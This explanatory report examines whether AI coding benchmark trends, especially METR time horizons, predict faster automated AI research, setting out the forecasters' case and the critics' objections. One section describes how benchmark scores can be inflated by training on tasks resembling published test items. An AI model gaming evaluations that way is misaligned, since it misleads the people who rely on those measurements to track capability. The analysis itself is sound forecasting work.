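# Coding benchmark trends as leading indicators of faster AI research

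## What coding benchmarks measure and why forecasters use them

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers run an AI model on the tasks and publish the share it completes as a score. Software developers use the scores to choose between models, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves.

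That date matters because AI that can improve AI might create a feedback loop, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some observers think researchers' current use of AI tools is the start of such a loop, while others think it looks more mundane.

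Much of the evidence in this debate comes from a few organisations. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027.

### A task, a test and a score

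*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, usually a user's bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before the issue was addressed.

Suppose a user of a charting library reports that the program crashes whenever a chart contains no data. The model receives the report and the codebase, and has to write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one of these, such as a test that draws an empty chart, failed before the human developers fixed the bug and passed afterwards. Others, typically about 50, check that features that used to work still do. Nobody reads the patch, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.

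The average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fix averages about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. The best model Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

Percentage scores of this kind are easy to understand but hard to use in forecasts. Once models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, and Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between precision and range in benchmark design. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of very different difficulty measure a wide range with more noise. A score of 60% on one benchmark also can't be converted into a score on another, or into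 an amount of work.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind most current forecasts, uses a length of time instead of a percentage score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second. Converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour. Rewriting a trading simulator to run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours.

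Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task, and the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

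$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*) if the logarithms are natural.

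Take an invented model that makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time for the task | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | even |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, so the results exactly fit a logistic curve with *h* at one hour and *β* at 1. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, but this fourfold ratio is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

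Now suppose the next model comes out six months later with a 50% horizon of two hours. The horizon has doubled in six months, so its doubling time is six months. Getting from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, so at that pace a model with a month-long horizon would arrive about three years and eight months after the first model. Horizons appeal to forecasters because they can keep growing, whereas a percentage score can't rise above 100. For real models, Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

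The hour in a "one-hour horizon" is the time a human needs to do the task. The term does not mean that the model works for an hour or that anyone can safely leave it alone for one, a point that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes in its own projection. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, one of the papers behind *AI 2027*, estimated from METR's data that the AI systems worked roughly five times faster than the people did.

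The 50% and 80% horizons also come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are less independent than they look. METR (2026) warns that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. In the invented example, if the model passes 12 of the four-hour attempts instead of 6 and all other results stay the same, the refitted curve is flatter. The 50% horizon rises to about 77 minutes, but the 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to about 11, even though the model does no worse on any task.

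The curve is also based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

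### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to deal with saturated benchmarks is to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C a hard one. B's two scores help show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C even though they never took the same test. Item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing, uses many such overlaps to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together.

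The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project took the current growth rate to be 15 points a year. Epoch also publishes curves showing the expected score on each benchmark for a model at a given ECI.

The ECI also covers mathematics, general knowledge and writing, so a model's score can rise without the model getting better at coding. Anthropic computes its own index, which has not always followed the same trend as Epoch's, so an ECI figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose index it comes from. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found no clear explanation for the difference but guessed that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, meaning tasks in which the model acts over many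 steps.

### Where coding sits in AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training method would let a model learn from less data. The researcher first has to decide whether to test this idea ahead of a dozen others. Someone then writes and debugs the code for the experiment, which runs for hours or weeks on expensive chips that other teams also want. Afterward, people look at the results, argue about whether the effect is real, and choose what to try next.

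*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and skill at it is called research taste. Implementation covers coding, running and monitoring experiments. Epoch AI divides the work more finely, listing over sixty tasks in six categories and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

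Kokotajlo and Lifland expected implementation to be easier to automate because code is plentiful as training data and can be tested automatically. The researchers in the field whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* similarly considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Coding benchmarks therefore cover the part of research that most people expected AI to automate first, and provide much less direct evidence about the rest.

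### The milestones

Forecasts need a finishing line, and the AI Futures Project has supplied the ones in widest use.

The **superhuman coder**, the milestone from *AI 2027*, is loosely an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition does not include choosing which experiments to run.

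The **Automated Coder** has since replaced the superhuman coder as the group's main coding milestone. It is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact version, in which the AI must do all the coding alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as human coders would without AI. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed. Since the milestone only compares two losses, a company could reach it and still have good reasons to employ engineers.

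The **Superhuman AI Researcher** milestone extends the idea to research taste. Roughly, it is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *AI 2027* again required a thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers. The later model dropped those multiples. It requires the full abilities of an Automated Coder, plus research taste as good as the company would have if all its researchers matched its best one.

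Forecasters rely on judgement to estimate the gap between coding and research ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they guessed that closing the gap would take about four years if only humans did the work and computing power stayed fixed.

### Three kinds of speedup

Claims that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to at least three quantities. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of all research staff, across both coding and non-coding work. Progress speedup is the factor by which AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would. It is usually smaller than labour uplift because research also needs computing power, which does not increase when staff work faster.

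Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and the time-horizon paper's lead author, calculates how much coding uplift, labour uplift and overall progress can differ. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest case, this corresponds to a coding uplift of 8. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, labour uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8. To estimate the uplift in overall progress, he raises labour uplift to the power 0.55, a rough rule from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt, and gets about 1.8.

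So 8, 2.8 and 1.8 could all describe one company in the same quarter. Anthropic had stated in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that this can be consistent with a labour uplift above 2, because the company was probably estimating overall progress and he was estimating labour uplift. His starting figure of 8 is the least certain part of the calculation, since AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift is nearer 2.5.

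### What a leading indicator has to do

Forecasters use coding benchmarks, though imperfect, because the alternatives have problems too. The AI Futures Project reviewed those alternatives in 2025. One was expert opinion, but a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Another was extrapolating AI companies' revenue, but it is unclear how much revenue would count as success. Benchmark trends at least measure what AI systems can do, and in early 2026 the AI Futures Project still called METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By its next update, the group gave more weight to estimates of coding uplift, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

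Forecasters want these measures to be leading indicators, which change before the thing being predicted. Economists use building permits this way because builders need permits months before a house is finished, and a rise in permits has usually been followed by a rise in new houses through many cycles. To work the same way, coding scores would have to rise before research speeds up, which is plausible if AI masters coding before research taste. They would also have to be reliable enough that a jump reflects more than a lucky choice of tasks. Finally, a given rise in scores would have to keep corresponding to about the same change in research speed, even as companies train their models on tasks that resemble the tests.

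Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. A university can check an entrance exam's predictive validity by comparing applicants' marks with their grades three years later. AI benchmarks are seldom checked this way, and *AI Measurement Science* observes that their designers often work without any formal notion of validity. The check is unusually hard for forecasts of faster AI research, because there are no past cases of automated AI research to compare the scores with. Forecasters have to use nearer outcomes instead, such as how quickly engineers finish their work with AI and whether project maintainers accept the code.

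Those who review AI companies also want earlier signals. METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), recommended that Anthropic supplement its staff surveys with evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators of AI progress". Coding scores are public, frequent and cheap compared with most such evidence. The question is whether their growth reliably predicts faster AI research, and how far ahead.

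## The case for treating coding trends as an early warning

The most prominent defenders of coding trends are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Ajeya Cotra and some of her colleagues at METR. They treat coding scores as an early sign of faster research rather than a direct measure of research ability, based on five premises: much of AI research is software work, AI's coding ability has grown at a steady exponential rate, researchers can measure it earlier and better than other research skills, AI companies train for coding and adopt it first, and faster coding helps them build better models. If all five hold, coding scores should rise well before research speeds up.

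### Much of AI research is software work

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), Lifland said he starts with coding because it is the part of research for which he has a trend to extrapolate. He first estimates when coding will be automated, then how long it will take to get from there to full research automation.

The evidence that AI can take over a useful share of this work comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Owen's interviews as a sign that AI already does some of the time-consuming engineering, but cautions that researchers at leading companies have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

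If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take a human expert several months, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Many AI research projects are no longer than that. The comparison favors AI, though, because METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks with a clear goal, and a model that can do three months of programming can't necessarily find a good research question in that time.

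### Coding ability has grown steadily

This premise has the most data behind it. Kwa and colleagues' seven-month doubling time for 2019–2025 now looks slow for recent models. METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and found faster growth with the new version. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project.

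The growth also continued through a change in training methods. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts that few people in AI were thinking about long tasks in 2020. Later, companies began deliberately training models to take many actions in a row and rewarded them for the right outcome. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a single technique. But METR's researchers noted that the extra speed could be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow again.

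In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human working times. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

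Errors in the level of METR's time horizons matter less to forecasts because the horizons grow exponentially. If every horizon is really 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, models will reach any given horizon about 1.2 doublings later, a delay of about five months at four months per doubling.

Steady growth doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Underestimates like hers would make an early-warning system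 give its warning late.

### Coding is easier to measure than other research skills

In late 2023 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, invited researchers to propose difficult, realistic benchmarks for AI agents. She also invited proposals for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and randomised trials. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the benchmark call drew many applications and the other call far fewer. She thinks this is because good measures outside benchmarks are harder to come up with.

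A measurable trend helps forecasters estimate when a milestone will arrive. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a leading AI company assumed, for planning purposes, that horizons double every four months. A 40-hour horizon was then perhaps five doublings, or 20 months, away, and the researcher could "put it on a calendar". Another participant wanted to see an AI propose a new training idea and verify that it works on a large model. That would be much better evidence of research ability, but there is no measured trend to extrapolate, so it is hard to tell whether it is one year away or five.

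Nguyen and Fithian's statistical review also gives this premise some support. They found an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes, but concluded that human working time is a good guide overall to how difficult a software task is for AI. When the AI Futures Project began to favour coding uplift over time horizons in August 2026, it still listed "more measurable" as the main advantage of horizons.

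That advantage is shrinking. By early 2026 the best models had nearly saturated METR's tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and wrote in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task was to design an AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers can therefore test judgement as well, but people have to grade the results.

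### AI companies train for coding and adopt it first

The evidence is largely commercial. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That month, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub at about 4%.

Training methods favour coding too. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as it can with much code. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. AI companies also write a lot of software, so they can use a better coding model before releasing it.

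In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated how much notice the outside world would get. Narayanan expects AI's effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research, so the change will reach everyone else suddenly. If she is right, anyone who waits for AI to transform hospitals or law firms will get the warning too late, and the place to look for earlier signs is software work at AI companies.

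However, revenue is weaker evidence than it may seem, because customers could find the tools worth paying for without finishing their work any sooner.

### Faster coding leads to better models

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels the gain. More effort then produces better models.

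Support for this premise was mostly theoretical for a long time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, Davidson found the first step much more convincing. He changed his mind only a little about the second, because computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

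Because research also needs computing power, labour should speed up before overall progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to speed up research labour by a factor of roughly four to nine to double the overall pace of progress. Someone tracking labour would therefore see a large change while overall progress was only modestly faster.

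More automation won't necessarily speed up progress, though. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more AI labour just to maintain its current pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises this possibility, and coding scores alone can't rule it out.

### Why the measured slowdown might be temporary

In early 2025, while time horizons were growing quickly, a randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. At face value, this counts against treating coding trends as an early warning, since better coding scores had not made these developers faster.

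The usual answer is that the trial took place early, when the tools were weak and developers were still learning when to rely on them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she was glad to have the data but added, "I don't expect that to remain true". METR (2025) was itself concerned that people would conclude that AI tools are useless in general, when its own tests showed AI completing tasks of one to two hours and improving rapidly.

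Higher scores also normally take time to have effects, because people have to change how they work. Suppose usefulness trails the benchmark by a fixed year and horizons double every four months. A trial held today would then reflect a horizon one-eighth as long as the current one. Developers could be slower with AI now and much faster two years later, without any break in the trend.

Later evidence tends to support what these forecasters expected. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before. It called the data from its follow-up trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because more developers were refusing to take part or holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks made the measured speedup too low. Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value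 the tools, but METR has also found their own estimates of their speedup quite unreliable.

### What would count against the view

The claim that slowdowns are temporary needs a deadline, because a delay of unspecified length can explain any disappointing trial. If horizons grow eightfold a year for two more years and experienced developers still gain little from the newest tools, it will be hard to keep calling the slowdown temporary. METR's recruitment problem makes those gains difficult to measure. METR has considered remedies including shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks.

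A long plateau in time horizons would undermine the argument more directly, since the forecasts extrapolate their growth. The argument would also be weaker if coding scores kept climbing while models made no progress on tasks that require judgement. METR's November 2026 results fit that pattern so far, with exponential growth on some tasks and weak performance on judgement, but they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

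The strongest evidence against this case would be an AI company whose models improved no faster than before while AI did nearly all of the company's coding for a year or two. Coding trends would then be a poor indicator of faster research, though still a good one of coding automation.

### Why an early, imperfect measure can be worth having

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra ranked benchmarks as the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative, and she doubted that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm. She thought the strongest evidence would be a company noticing that it was making discoveries faster, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal". Her difficulty is finding evidence that is both early enough to act on and hard to dismiss.

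Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up inspections of AI companies. A measure that becomes conclusive six months before AI automates research comes a year too late. A less reliable measure that gives two years' notice leaves enough time, at the price of some false alarms. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > C,$$

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, *L* is the harm that preparation would prevent, and *C* is its cost. If two alarms in three are false, preparation still pays as long as it would prevent a harm more than three times its cost.

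Under the same formula, coding trends justify light precautions such as closer monitoring, but a long halt to AI development is far more burdensome and calls for stronger evidence. Most of Cotra's proposals are light precautions. She wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, including those of unreleased models, along with the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Narayanan, who rejects much of her outlook, told her that he strongly supports this kind of transparency. He also said that evidence of companies rapidly handing broad decisions to AI would substantially change his views.

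Later evidence can also be unclear to outsiders. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, outsiders can run coding benchmarks on any public model without permission.

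## The case against relying on coding trends

Critics of coding trends fall into two groups, both of which distrust time horizons. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to speed up research less than the curves imply. Thomas Kwa of METR, by contrast, expects fast automation but thinks time horizons are a poor way to predict when it will happen. He would rather measure directly how much AI speeds people up. The AI Futures Project now holds much the same view, although it built its earlier forecasts on time horizons.

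Flaws in METR's chart are not by themselves a reason to expect slow progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons "has huge weaknesses". They still gave median dates for an Automated Coder of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead), assuming companies go as fast as they can.

### Why some critics expect slower progress

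Benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, and much ordinary work can't be graded that way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. METR's researchers had already listed several such differences, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses their list to argue against them. None of METR's tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An engineer at an AI company might have to persuade another team to accept a change, share scarce chips with that team, and avoid crashing a training run that has been going for weeks. A test without these difficulties could easily lead people to overestimate how useful AI would be in that job.

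The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects this problem to get worse as tasks get longer. The goals of a months-long project may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that employers struggle to judge even human workers on such projects. The abilities researchers can measure may therefore increasingly differ from the ones they care about.

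Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that benchmarks are useful for tracking progress in AI methods, but that people mistake that progress for progress in applications. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, a test of legal knowledge far more than of the practical skills lawyers need.

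Defenders of coding trends accept much of this. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks don't always measure real-world usefulness. But if real work is harder than benchmark work by a constant factor, AI's ability to do real work will lag behind its benchmark performance and still grow at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing instead, and cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI manages far shorter tasks than the benchmark curves imply.

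The need for reliability is another reason to expect a delay. A 50% success rate is of little use when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that stricter reliability requirements can shrink a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

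A tenfold reduction equals about 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon only about 13 months later. This estimate holds only if highly reliable performance improves as fast as performance at 50% reliability, and nobody has the data to check. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, while his original paper used about 170 in total.

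Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) focus on **human bottlenecks** in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software work as deciding what to build, writing it, and then checking it and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up the writing, but the other two stages require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its users. In studies from before coding agents existed, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research on 100,000 GitHub developers, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

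That comparison is good evidence against using lines of code to measure output, but weaker evidence about AI research, because much research code never goes to customers. A script for a single experiment doesn't need years of maintenance, so a research team may spend less of its effort checking code than a software company does. It may spend more on deciding what to run, since choosing the wrong experiment can waste weeks of computing time.

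In a September 2026 note, Narayanan extended the argument to AI research. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between tasks, which is harder to formalise, and would remain a bottleneck. He also worries that researchers who rely on similar models will have similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances no faster.

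Narayanan's case doesn't depend on the current weaknesses of AI agents, so better scores on coding or research tasks can't refute it. His own research found limits in agents' creativity and judgement, but he sets those aside because developers might overcome them soon.

Davidson attributes Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup largely to extra AI labour. He thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck arguments, in which a shortage of computing power cancels the gain from that labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments at the same time. If so, AI labour explains less of the speedup.

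Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also doubts that faster research would sustain itself, and estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. He still expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a similar position, accepting that AI is already changing research jobs but rejecting a fast takeoff.

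### Why some who expect fast automation want another measure

Kwa has explained why he doesn't think his own paper's measure, the time horizon, translates into faster research. Doubling it doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Suppose a model needs help ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. A better model needs help only five times, but its mistakes are subtler and take twelve minutes each to sort out. The human spends an hour on the project in both cases.

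To turn a horizon into a speedup, researchers would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and coding by hand. Benchmark scores don't include this information. Kwa suggests getting it from coding tool logs or recordings of people's screens.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone for three years. Kwa says METR's tasks can't settle which, because none of them involve repeated exchanges with a person. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models misread what is on the screen.

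METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* leaves out time horizons because Kwa considers them "too poorly defined" to settle whether their growth will speed up. Assumptions about that speedup can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder by about two decades. Kwa's model starts instead from the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, which he guessed was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. His assumptions are deliberately cautious, but he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it.

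The AI Futures Project switched to coding uplift in August 2026 for similar reasons. Lifland and colleagues think it is easier to estimate how large a speedup an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need, and their uplift forecasts depend much less on whether growth will accelerate.

However, their results suggest that the choice may not matter much. Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three.

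Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what forecasters want to know, but it is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled coding speed in August 2026. The sources for that estimate ranged from METR's follow-up trial, with a lower figure of 1.04, to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. Tadepalli suspects that staff exaggerate when asked for a multiple, since people who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

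### How training can break the link

Both groups of critics worry about how coding scores relate to research speed. Forecasters need to know this relation as well as the trend in scores, and they have to estimate it from a short period when models were weaker than the ones they want to predict.

Suppose every past doubling of METR's time horizon came with a 20% increase in research speed. Four more doublings would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But if two of the four come from training on tasks that closely resemble the test, and the skill doesn't carry over to research, research would be only 1.44 times as fast, even though METR's chart would look the same.

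This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Building permits predict new houses because builders have no other use for them. If a city paid a bonus for every permit, builders would apply for permits they never meant to use.

AI companies could train their models specifically to do well on METR's test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks that take between one minute and 16 hours came from the HCAST collection, whose creators published a description of each task. A company could generate similar exercises or buy them from a data vendor, though this doesn't show that any company has done so.

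The link between coding benchmark trends and faster AI research could weaken even if nobody tried to raise METR's numbers, because companies can train models on any task that a program can grade. Kwa concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, benchmark designers must build more realistic tasks than the ones companies use for training, which is hard.

Defenders reply that the relation between scores and research speed doesn't need to be exact, because a warning that comes a year too early is still useful. They can also point out that training on test-like tasks does no harm if the skill transfers. AI companies sell coding agents, so they have good reason to train on work that resembles their customers', which would raise both scores and usefulness.

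Success on checkable tasks has also persuaded some doubters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answer. But his change of mind depends on extrapolating from those fields to AI research, and tests of judgement so far are less encouraging. Besides failing to design useful evaluations in METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

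### What would show that the critics are wrong

Naam acknowledges he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He wants Anthropic to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has released. If such data showed AI's horizon growing as fast on real company tasks as on benchmarks, his claim of a widening gap would be wrong. His doubts about self-improvement would be unfounded if the feedback turned out to be several times stronger than he estimates.

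Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden jump. If an AI company's progress accelerated sharply as AI took over its last research tasks, that would be strong evidence against his prediction. According to a participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also said he would significantly change his views if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. Whether today's agents meet that description is debatable.

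The sandwich argument is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to higher-level decisions whenever AI takes over the simpler ones, so almost any amount of delegation would fit their argument. A clearer test would be whether companies keep needing as much human judgement for each new model.

Measuring uplift repeatedly across several generations of models would help test the views of Kwa and the AI Futures Project. If uplift rose in step with time horizons, horizons would be a better measure than both think. If uplift stayed flat while horizons grew, both would be right about the measure but probably wrong to expect fast automation. Kwa proposes running randomised trials, grading records of real coding sessions, and giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones.

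Direct evidence has already changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speedup by that November had been less than 4%.

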